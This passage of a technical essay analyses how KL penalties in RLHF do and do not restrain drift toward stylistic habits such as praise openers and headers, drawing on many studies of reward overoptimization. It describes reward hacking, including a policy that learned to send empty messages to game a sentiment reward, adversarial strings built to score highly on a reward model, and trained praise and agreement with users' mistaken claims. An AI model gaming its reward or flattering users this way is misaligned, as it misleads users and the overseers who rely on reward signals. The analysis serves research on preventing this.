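A feature can become common even if the judge doesn't reward it. If the judge favors only headers, and training raises the share of responses with headers from 10% to 95% with the smallest possible KL divergence, the share with bold text rises from 10% to 76%. This happens with no additional KL divergence, because most of the reference model's responses with headers also have bold text. The judge's preferences alone therefore aren't enough to identify every feature that will become common.

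Correlation also lets weakly rewarded features reinforce each other. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.25 points would raise a single feature's frequency from 10% to 58% of responses. If headers and bold text each earn that bonus and overlap as above, the optimal policy uses each in 91% of responses, because most responses have both features or neither, and those with both earn a combined bonus of 0.5.

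Conversely, if two features rarely occur together, making both universal requires more KL divergence than the sum of the amounts each requires separately. For example, if the reference model almost never uses emoji in responses with formal headers, making every response include both requires a large KL divergence, even if each feature is common alone.

### Why real training costs more

A feature's base rate can vary widely between prompts. Suppose the reference model opens with praise on 19.9% of responses to personal questions but only 0.1% of responses to coding questions, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The overall base rate is 10%, but opening every response with praise requires an average KL divergence of 4.26 nats, not 2.30. With the same bonus of 0.5 and β of 0.1, the optimal policy would open with praise 97% of the time on personal questions and 13% of the time on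 coding questions, for an overall rate of 55%. The 94% figure holds only if the base rate is about the same on every prompt. A developer who wants to predict how common a feature will become should therefore measure its base rate separately for different kinds of prompt.

Reaching the floor also requires training to find the tilted policy, which a language model may not be able to represent. An opener is easy because the model needs to change only its first few choices. A feature that can appear anywhere is harder, because the model would have to adjust each token's probability according to the chance that the feature will still appear later. Dymetman notes that researchers suspect the ideal policy can be out of reach even when the feature is just the presence of a particular word.

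His toy experiment gives an example of this. The model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence earns a point if its first and last tokens match. The reference model passes about 35% of the time, so a model that always passes could have a KL divergence from it as low as 1.05 nats. But the trained model can see only the previous token, so it has no access to the first token when it writes the last. With β at 0.1, it ended up writing one sequence almost exclusively, although nine would have passed. If the reference model gave that sequence a probability of 1 in 27, the average across all possible sequences, the divergence was about 3.3 nats. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but large language models can see the whole response so far, so it doesn't indicate how large the excess divergence is in practice.

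Training may not reach the optimum even if the policy can represent it. *Rate or Fate?* analyzes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. In its mathematical model, without a KL penalty, the policy drifts towards a single correct solution even when the grader rewards all correct solutions equally. A KL penalty counteracts this drift. For a stylistic feature, the equivalent would be a policy that learns one stock compliment where the reference model had many, which would raise the KL divergence more than is needed to make compliments common.

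*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some experimental support. It proves that, under the ordinary KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's mix of correct answers. The researchers trained small neural networks on a simulated task with several correct answers, calculating the score and penalty exactly to avoid sampling noise. At about 96% accuracy, networks trained with the ordinary penalty had moved further from the reference mix than networks trained with a penalty on that mix alone.

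In language models, the excess over the minimum can be large. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. They attribute this to each training step modifying the policy from the previous step, whereas best-of-n always samples from the reference model. Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the comparison does not show how close a well-tuned penalty could bring a policy to the minimum.

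## How a few tokens decide the rest of a response

Each token depends on the text before it, so the reference model is likely to follow "Great question!" with a warm, chatty answer. A policy can therefore make such answers common just by writing that opener more often.

### Where the divergence arises

Suppose again that the reference model opens 10% of its responses with praise and the policy opens 95% that way, and that the first token determines whether a response opens with praise. If the policy matches the reference model's probabilities for every later token, the first token accounts for the full 1.99 nats of KL divergence.

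The later text still changes. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistaken claim in 40% of responses that open with praise and 10% of others. If the share of responses that open with praise rises from 10% to 95%, agreement with the mistake rises from 13% to 38.5%, with no KL divergence beyond that from the change in openings.

Many features depend on more than the first token. Take a policy that always shows a feature with the smallest possible KL divergence. By Bayes' rule, its log ratio at each token is

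log [ P(feature | text including this token) / P(feature | text before it) ]

where P is the reference model's own probability that the finished response will have the feature. Adding these terms along a response cancels everything except the starting probability, p, and leaves log(1/p), the minimum from the previous section. The formula also shows which tokens account for it. If 10% of the reference model's responses have headers, an opening such as "Here's a guide" might raise the chance of a header to 40%, which contributes 1.39 nats. The mark that begins the first header raises the chance to 100% and contributes the other 0.92. Nothing after that adds to the total. Tokens like these, whose choice strongly changes the probable rest of the response or the judge's score, are high-leverage tokens.

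*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) measured how much the first token, usually a word like "First", "Let" or "To", affects solutions to math problems. On a set of grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first token an average probability of 65%, and its 20th choice about 1 in 77,000. The researchers forced the model to begin with each of its top 20 choices and let it finish normally. Accuracy hardly changed, at 87.7% for the most likely token and 85.4% for the 20th. But when they deleted the first token and compared the meaning of what remained, solutions with varied first tokens differed from one another more than ordinary samples did, so the first token had changed how the model solved the problem.

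High leverage does not guarantee a low KL divergence. If those probabilities were the same on every problem, always using the most likely choice would produce a KL divergence of 0.43 nats, and always using the 20th most likely would produce about 11.

Kim and No also found that an opener can become more common even when no judge favors it. During training with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, the probability of the most common first token rose steadily. GRPO gives every token in a successful solution the same credit, so it rewards a common opener for solutions that the opener did little to produce.

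### From base model to assistant

The best-known evidence that training changes only a few tokens comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with the assistants that developers made from them. They had the assistant write a response by always choosing its most probable token, then gave each partial response to the base model and noted how highly it ranked the assistant's next token.

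Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the assistant's tokens were also the base model's first choice. In three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "Great" in friendly openers, "Here" and "1" introducing lists, and "Remember" before a closing reminder. The facts in the answers, such as the name and weight of a dog breed, mostly came from tokens the base model would have chosen anyway. The KL divergence between the assistant and the base model also fell as the response went on.

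*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses this observation to steer a base model without training it. The base model writes until no candidate for the next token has a high probability, and then a much smaller assistant model supplies the next word. In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 get called back, and the question is how many did not make the cut. Llama-2-70b on its own answered 21. After the small model inserted "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", Llama-2-70b worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

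On a task that involved joining the last letters of words, a large base model from the Gemma 2 family scored 6.7% and a small assistant model scored 4.7%. Together they scored 86%. The small model supplied about 10% of the tokens. The large model could already do the task and needed only the right beginnings.

Fei and colleagues also found that base models are usually uncertain where assistants depart from them. Positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 50% made up 11% of the total but included more than 80% of the clear departures. This helps explain why style is relatively easy to shift. If a model gives the next token a 99% probability, making it always produce a different one requires a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats at that position. Where the probability is spread over many tokens, an alternative may already have a 10% probability, and making the model always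 produce it requires only 2.3 nats.

Changing a small share of tokens can still produce a large KL divergence. A token outside the base model's top three has a probability of at most 25%, so writing it almost every time adds at least about 1.4 nats. Fifteen such tokens, or 5% of a 300-token response, would add at least about 21 nats. Lin and colleagues' result shows that the changes are few and mostly stylistic, but not that they would keep the KL divergence small.

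It also describes a larger change than a KL penalty usually restrains, because the change includes supervised fine-tuning. The reference model may already have much of the assistant's style.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens as models wrote stories. In one training pipeline, supervised fine-tuning cut the number from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then reduced it only to 2.17. Supervised fine-tuning also had the larger effect on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but DPO had the larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter version. These figures measure how predictable the models became, not their KL divergence from the reference model, but they are a reason not to attribute all of an assistant's style to reinforcement learning.

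### Comparing a policy with its own reference model

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama 3 policy trained with several rounds of DPO to the supervised model it started from. Across 1,000 instructions, the KL divergence between them was high in the early tokens and fell considerably as the response continued.

The researchers then had the policy write only the first part of each response and the reference model write the rest. They scored the results with FsfairX, one of the reward models in Zhang and colleagues' paired tests. At a given KL divergence, these responses scored higher than those from a baseline that blended the two models' predictions at every token. This would be expected if the early tokens account for much of the reward and the reference model can continue from them. But the experiment covered only one policy and one judge, and the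 reward could come from a better plan for the answer as well as from a more pleasing style.

The same paper suggests that judges can learn much of what they reward from the beginnings of responses. A reward model trained on only the first 40% of each response in a preference dataset scored 76.4% on a standard benchmark, compared with 75.9% for one trained on full responses. Training on only the first 25% lowered the score to 69.9%. Even 25% of a response is much longer than an opener, though. In a separate test that kept only the first 10% of each response, average accuracy fell from 88% to 70.5%, so the first few words cannot account for everything the reward models learned.

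Divergence can also fall with position because models generally become more certain as a response goes on, and two models that are nearly certain of the same token have little room to differ. Yang and colleagues showed this growing certainty by replacing the beginning of a response with random tokens. The number of plausible next tokens jumped, then fell again as the model continued, in both base models and assistants. Some of the decline that Qi and colleagues observed may come from this general trend rather than from anything specific to preference training.

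Training does not always concentrate its changes at the start of a response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that trains reasoning models to consider safety throughout their reasoning. On safety prompts, the KL divergence from the original model stayed high through the reasoning and the final answer, while on general prompts it stayed very low. Where the divergence occurs depends on what the training rewards and on how much of that behavior the original model will continue by itself.

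### Swapping tokens between models

Researchers can test whether a few changed tokens cause a change in behavior by swapping those tokens between models. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026) did this in *Sparse but Critical* with Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on math problems. One version used the DAPO recipe, and the other used SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe based on GRPO.

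The team first had each trained model solve problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and compared its next-token probabilities with the original model's at every position. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why its changes were so sparse. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed many more positions, so not all training produces such sparse changes.

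On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to high-level choices about how to proceed, and the late rise to changes in how the model formats its answer and when it stops. Individual responses varied widely, with large differences scattered throughout.

Even at the positions that changed most, training rarely introduced an unlikely token. The trained model's top choice was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

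In the swapping experiment, the original model wrote the solutions, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a set threshold. With SimpleRL, replacing 3.86% of the tokens, or about 38 per response, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model's accuracy. The stronger DAPO model required replacing about 7.8% of tokens, or 280 per response, which raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%.

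The reverse swap removed the gains. When the SimpleRL model wrote the solutions and the original model replaced 5% of the tokens, accuracy fell from 25.5% to below 8.3%. For DAPO, replacing about 10% reduced accuracy from 44.8% to below 8.5%. A human reader might have considered many of the replacement tokens interchangeable with the originals.

These models were rewarded for correct final answers, so the experiment shows that a few tokens can greatly affect a response but provides no evidence about judge bias. Unlike the effect in the opener example, the change in accuracy was gradual as the number of swaps increased. Swapping the first few tokens had a measurable effect, but recovering the full gain took dozens or hundreds of swaps, at positions the researchers could find only because they already had the trained model.

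The sparsity figures do not give the total KL divergence either. In a long solution, 3,000 positions with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats each would add up to 3 nats, which is more than the praise opener requires.

### A one-time switch that lasts

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect that an early switch can have lasting effects. The paper considers a reference model that learns to imitate trusted people, and examines how much KL divergence a policy needs to stop imitating them and maximize its reward.

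Their theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the people's behavior and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that fits the data can be modified to switch to maximizing reward once some new kind of event occurs. The original and modified programs make identical predictions until that event, so they fit past data equally well, and the modified one gets less weight only because it is longer.

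If the added instruction takes 20 bits, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of at least about one in a million. A policy can then make the switch with a KL divergence of at most 13.9 nats. This is the same log(1/p) limit as before, but here p comes from the length of a description instead of a count of responses. The limit doesn't grow with the length of the behavior that follows. More training data helps only slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

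No computer can run this ideal imitator, and a real language model resembles it only loosely, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in practice. They used Mixtral, an open language model without assistant training, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. A policy based on the same model wrote the teacher's lines. After each reply from the student, a sentiment classifier gave the policy between 0 and 1 points according to how positive the reply was. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

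The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty per token, but had trouble tuning it. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough score, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the policy from learning. They instead gave the policy a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode and built the limit into the network, which set how much of the remaining budget to use on each token.

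With 20 nats of KL divergence, the policy learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then usually empty too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode and so earned more points. A large share of the KL divergence came from the first few empty lines. After that, the empty lines already in the transcript made more of them likely, and Mixtral would probably have continued the pattern on its own. With 10 nats, the policy moved in the same direction but could not reach complete silence.

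The trained policies were worse teachers than the original model. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts from both and judged the teacher's quality and how complex or unpredictable its behavior was.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 20-nat policy | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| Original model against 10-nat policy | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
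| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and trained the policies further with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL divergence allowed per token. The share of empty lines stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although one might expect a lower average to move the teacher's behavior closer to the original model's. The longer episode gave the policy more time to benefit from a switch it had already made. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

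The experiment is good evidence that a change can last after most of its KL divergence has accumulated. It is weaker evidence on whether such changes are possible within a small budget. Silence was rare in the original model, and 10 nats, enough to make a one-in-22,000 behavior universal, did not produce complete silence, whereas the praise opener requires about 2 nats. The study also involved only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the policy had learned too little, and its reward was much cruder than a modern judge's.

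### Which features continue by themselves

For a feature that appears several times in a response, the total KL divergence depends on how much each appearance raises the probability of the next. Suppose the reference model uses headers in 10% of its responses, but once it has written one header, it gives each following section a header 95% of the time. Always writing five headers adds 2.30 nats for the first and 0.05 for each of the other four, or about 2.5 in total. Now suppose the model ends each paragraph with an emoji 10% of the time, whether or not earlier paragraphs ended with one. Always ending all five paragraphs with an emoji adds 11.5 nats.

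The KL divergence required also depends on the judge's standard. If the judge gives the bonus for a single emoji anywhere in the response, about 41% of the reference model's five-paragraph responses already qualify, and raising that share to 100% requires only 0.89 nats.

Studies of repetition suggest that many formatting features behave more like the headers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated a sentence several times in a row and measured the probability a language model assigned to each copy. After one earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable. The probability kept rising with further copies until it leveled off. The effect was stronger for ordinary sentences than for strings of random words. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found the same growth, and *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found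 that even a single repeated token can trigger it.

These experiments used exact repetition, whereas lists and headers repeat only their markers. But the markers are identical tokens in similar positions, and in a numbered list, "1." makes a later "2." likely. The stronger effect for likely text also fits the base-rate argument, since a format the reference model already uses fairly often should be easier to sustain than one it almost never uses.

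The table applies this reasoning to common features. The last column is a prediction from the mechanism, not a measurement.

| Feature | Where the policy must depart from the reference model | Expected KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening praise | The first few tokens | Once per response |
| Numbered or bulleted list | The first marker | Mostly once, plus some for items beyond the usual number |
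| Headers | The first header, or the opening that leads to it | Mostly once |
| Bold text | The first label in a series, or each separate phrase | Mostly once for labels, repeated for scattered emphasis |
| Emoji | The first in a regular pattern, or each separate emoji | Mostly once for a pattern, repeated otherwise |
| Warm or formal tone | The first sentence or two | Mostly once, if the reference model keeps to the tone |
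| No hedging | Each claim that the reference model might hedge | Repeated |
| Closing offer of more help | The end of the response | Once per response |

Leaving out hedges is the clearest case of a repeated choice, although earlier text can make later hedges less likely. If an answer contains eight claims and the reference model would hedge each one 30% of the time, never hedging requires about 2.9 nats of KL divergence when the choices are independent. If a confident first claim reduces the chance of hedging each later one to 10%, the total falls to about 1.1 nats.

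Tone is harder to classify because no single token determines it. The previous section's figure of 15 nats for slightly more formal wording assumed that the policy had to shift probability toward formal wording at every token. If a formal first sentence leads the reference model to stay formal, most of the later shifts are unnecessary.

Two other studies give a rough idea of how long an early influence lasts. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked a Llama 2 model's attention to its initial instructions, meaning the weight it gave those tokens when predicting the next one. This weight stayed nearly constant within a turn but fell considerably from one turn to the next. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models depart from an assigned persona as a conversation continues, in one study within eight rounds. Both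 papers concern instructions in the prompt rather than a tone the model set in its own opening, so they support the prediction for tone only indirectly.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compared base models with assistants and found the largest differences in roughly the first 10 tokens. Adjusting only a simple final layer of the base model nearly eliminated those early differences but was less effective later in the response, so some of what training changes after the opening is more than the continuation of a style.

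A developer can test whether a feature sustains itself by inserting its first instance into responses from the reference model and letting the model continue. If a single header leads to headers throughout, the policy has to depart little from the reference model after that first header. If the feature soon disappears, the policy must keep departing from the reference model to sustain it.

In a conversation, even the opener is a repeated choice, because each reply has one. But the base rate may change along the way. If the assistant's previous three replies all opened with praise, the reference model may be much more likely than usual to open the next one with praise, and the policy then needs less KL divergence to do so.

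## Why the KL figure does not show which features have drifted

Developers usually track a policy's drift with a single KL figure, but very different changes can produce the same figure. Gao and colleagues pointed this out in 2022. Their study is the source of the argument about small budgets, and it also provides some of the best evidence for relying on KL divergence anyway.

### The gold and proxy experiment

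Measuring true quality is expensive because people have to judge it. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern called overoptimization.

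Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (A − B · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (A − B · log d)

The constants A and B differ for each method and proxy. A sets the size of the early gain, and B sets how soon the decline begins. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(A/B − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller B and so allowed more optimization before the decline.

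The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to about 10. They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds at very small divergences, because its slope at zero is infinite. A policy that had changed only its opener would have a very small divergence, so the formula may not apply to it.

Without a penalty, the KL divergence under reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so reinforcement learning reached a much higher divergence than best-of-n for similar gains. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores. The researchers concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized.

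In another set of runs, the researchers added a KL penalty and varied its coefficient. A larger coefficient stopped the drift sooner, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. The proxy score at a given divergence was higher with the penalty, however, so the policy earned a higher score from the judge with no additional gain in quality. A policy that concentrated on features that add little KL divergence would produce this pattern, although the researchers didn't check which features changed. They also warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings.

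"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" argues that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could change a policy's behavior, and that some changes increase the KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward score. The paper offers both points as reasoning and does not test them.

### Probability and meaning

KL divergence depends on how probable each token is under the two models, not on what the tokens mean. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a small cat and the question of what it shows. The reference model puts most of its probability on "cat", one policy puts it on "kitten", and another puts it on "table". Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, rates the two policies as equally far from the reference, although only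 "table" is a wrong answer.

Harmless changes in style also add to the KL divergence. Suppose that at one point in a response, the reference model writes "large" 90% of the time and "big" 10%, while the policy writes "big" 95% of the time. This substitution adds 1.99 nats, as much as raising the frequency of the praise opener from 10% to 95%.

A real improvement can also produce a KL divergence of 2 nats. Best-of-19 sampling has a KL divergence of about 2.0 nats from the reference model. If response quality follows a normal distribution and the judge ranks responses perfectly, the chosen response is on average about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one. A KL divergence of 2 nats could therefore reflect much better answers, a new compliment at the start of each answer, or a preference for the word "big". More generally, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026)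 describes KL divergence as combining all token-level changes into one number without distinguishing between them.

Na and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which penalizes moving probability between tokens less when their meanings are similar, as with "cat" and "kitten". Policies trained with this distance won more comparisons than policies trained with KL divergence. But the Wasserstein distance still compares models one token at a time, and the similarity between two tokens is a poor guide to whether choosing one of them will lead to a page of headers.

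### Averages over tokens and prompts

The praise opener's 2 nats average 0.004 nats per token over a 500-token response. A policy would have the same average if, at every token, the reference model chose evenly between two words and the policy picked one of them 54.5% of the time. Readers would notice the same compliment at the top of nearly every answer, but few would notice this slight preference for certain words.

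Other drift makes the change even harder to spot. If training has already shifted the rest of the response by 0.01 nats per token, the opener raises the average from 0.010 to 0.014, and a slightly higher learning rate might do the same. Plotting the divergence at each position would show that something had changed at the start of the response, but not whether it was a new compliment or a switch between "Sure" and "Certainly".

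Averaging over prompts can also hide a large change that affects only a few of them. Suppose the policy learns to give more praise only when users share their own writing, and such prompts make up 5% of the total. If the reference model praised 10% of that writing and the policy praises all of it, regardless of quality, the divergence is 2.30 nats on those prompts but only about 0.12 nats averaged over all prompts.

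### Estimates from sampled responses

The plain estimate of KL divergence from sampled responses averages −log r, where r is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. This average can be negative, so many training libraries instead average r − 1 − log r, which John Schulman proposed in 2020 and which is never negative.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell compared these methods in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), using a GPT-2 model they had trained to write positive film reviews. With one response to each of 512 prompts, the plain estimate averaged 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Schulman's version averaged 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54, more than the entire divergence of the praise opener. With ten responses per prompt, that standard deviation was still 0.79.

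The plain estimate was steady because it averaged over 512 prompts. Its standard deviation of 0.16 implies that single responses typically fell about 3.6 nats above or below the average for their prompt. A 2-nat change on every prompt would stand out from the noise in the estimate, but the 0.12 nats from praising users' writing would not.

Schulman's version can also mislead for the praise opener. Suppose the policy has gone from opening with praise 10% of the time to 99.9%, a true divergence of 2.29 nats. Each response with praise contributes 1.40 to the estimate, and each response without it contributes 892. A batch of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing only responses with praise, which gives an estimate of 1.40, about 40% too low. The average over very many batches is correct, but a developer looking at a typical batch would underestimate the drift.

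Amini and colleagues recommend calculating the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position in the sampled responses. This reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. For a feature that depends only on the first token, it removes all the sampling noise, because only the prompt comes before that token.

The effect of the KL penalty also depends on where the estimate is applied. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that subtracting the plain estimate from the reward pushes the policy in the intended direction on average, while adding it directly to the loss, which training minimizes, produces an average push of zero. A developer who adds it to the loss would have a KL penalty that only adds noise, whatever the value of β.

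GRPO usually adds Schulman's version to the loss. The formula that Shah and colleagues derive implies that, at each token, this penalizes the divergence from the reference model to the policy, which is the opposite direction to the one developers report. For the praise opener, the divergence in that direction is 2.38 nats at a rate of 95% and 5.89 at 99.9%, and it has no upper limit. With a bonus of 0.5 points and β at 0.1, the opener would still settle at about 82% of responses, compared with 94% when the penalty uses the reported direction, so the same β restrains the feature more in GRPO's usual implementation.

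### A reference model that already has the habit

A KL divergence of zero means that the policy matches the reference model, including its habits. If the reference model opens 90% of its responses with praise, a policy can open every response with praise at a divergence of 0.11 nats.

A habit can persist even when the judge scores it lower than the alternative. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the optimal policy under a KL penalty inherits the reference model's preferences. Suppose the reference model opens with praise 80% of the time, but the judge's scores imply that people would choose the version without praise in 60% of comparisons. With a KL coefficient β of 1, training reduces praise only to 73%, and the KL divergence is 0.015 nats. The paper also shows that replacing KL divergence with other f-divergences does not remove this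 bias.

The starting model can also influence the judge. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a base model whose correct answers also tend to sound confident. A reward model trained on its responses learns to reward confidence, and then reinforces confident answers from the policy.

### A reference model that changes during training

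Some developers replace the reference model partway through training. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a small reasoning model in eight consecutive stages and repeatedly reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy, because the KL term had grown until it dominated training and slowed learning. After a reset, the measured divergence starts again from zero.

NVIDIA's rewards came mostly from checkable answers, but a judge's bonus would accumulate across resets in the same way. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the optimal policy after i rounds is the same as the optimal policy with the original reference and β divided by i.

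Suppose the judge gives praise a bonus of 0.1 points and β is also 0.1. With a fixed reference, the opener would rise from 10% of responses to 23% and stop there. If each round trains to the optimum and the developer then resets the reference, five rounds give these results:

| Round | Responses opening with praise | KL from the current reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
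| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats | 0.07 nats |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 nats | 0.41 nats |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 nats | 1.00 nats |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 nats | 1.58 nats |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 nats | 1.96 nats |

No round shows more than 0.12 nats, and even the sum of the five figures is only 0.42.

Resets can still be worthwhile. In summarization experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues found that policies trained with resets reached higher gold scores than policies trained with any fixed β at the same divergence from the initial model. But gold scores measure overall quality, so a habit could have spread unnoticed.

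*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, warns that refreshing the reference "changes what KL means" and prefers a fixed one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds in which developers also retrain the reward model. It found that restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice but left less room for optimization. Developers who reset the reference can also measure divergence from the original, but this would not reveal habits the original picked up from an earlier generation of models.

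### What KL divergence does predict

For a fixed training method, KL divergence is still a useful sign of overall quality. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence. *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which the divergence from a fixed reference kept climbing while performance on held-out tests fell, typically between steps 100 and 300. The reward was rising steadily at the time, so of the two, only the KL figure was a warning sign.

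KL divergence can also predict how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks and measured how much worse they became at older ones. The divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. They measured divergence from the original model to the trained one, so their figures are not directly comparable with the usual KL penalty.

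*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) uses drift to decide which of several rewards to trust. The method trains briefly on each reward alone and gives priority to the one that moves the policy least, because easily exploited rewards may pull the policy towards shortcuts. In every setting tested, it rightly ranked correctness above secondary rewards such as brevity. But a reward for opening with praise might pass the same test. If the reference model already opens 10% of its responses with praise, the policy can do so every time with a KL divergence of only about 2.30 nats.

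In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, addressed how large a KL budget should be. Their answer depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. With a budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min( log M, K )

If the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K). A similar argument limits what a policy can learn from M comparisons, because they cover at most 2M responses. Once K exceeds about log M, further drift adds little true quality and increases the risk of overoptimization.

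To test the part involving M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and measured the best gold score each proxy could achieve. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation. It fitted far better than M or the square root of M, but for the smallest proxy its fit was statistically indistinguishable from that of log M. The tests used best-of-n and reweighted samples from the reference model, so they do not show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning would follow the same law.

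A budget chosen this way leaves plenty of room for stylistic habits. If we ignore constants, a dataset of size 300,000 would justify a budget of about 12.6 nats (ln 300,000), enough to raise six independent features from 10% to 95% of responses.

The law can hold even when this happens, because it describes average quality, and individual prompts can behave differently. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", the best of 100 was about a tornado, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole. The gold score rose, fell and rose again, and the pothole answer scored higher than the sponge answer.

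That last score also shows that a gold model can be wrong. Both scaling studies used a reward model as the ground truth, and that model may share the proxy's biases. If both models give higher scores to responses with headers, an increase in headers will look like an improvement in quality.

Even a perfect measure of quality might barely reflect a new habit. Suppose one policy uses 10 nats of divergence entirely for better content, while another uses 8 nats for content and 2 for opening with praise, which makes its answers neither better nor worse. If quality gains grow with the square root of the divergence used for content, the second policy still achieves 89% of the first one's improvement. The two policies have the same KL figure and similar average quality, but 95% of the second policy's responses now begin with a compliment.

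## Which exploits a KL penalty does stop

A KL penalty works best against text that the reference model would almost never write, such as the gibberish GPT-2 learned to produce when a sentiment classifier judged its output.

To measure how unlikely an exploit of this kind is under a reference model, Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for token strings that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, would score highly. The reference model was Llama 2 7B Chat. The best string scored about 2.6 points more than the reference model's average response. But the string's 133 tokens had a total natural log probability of about −1,340 under the reference model, so each token was, on average, about as unlikely as one picked at random from the model's vocabulary.

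A policy that wrote this string in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by only 0.026 points. With the same divergence, a policy could instead write only responses that rank among the reference model's best 1 in 630,000. The score gain from the string would exceed the KL penalty only if β were below about 0.002, a fiftieth of the commonly used 0.1.

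A small KL budget can also help when the judge is wrong mainly about the best responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculated how a policy's win rate changes with KL divergence under different kinds of judge error. When the judge misranked high-scoring responses, performance could look acceptable at a small divergence and collapse at a larger one.

### How protection depends on rarity

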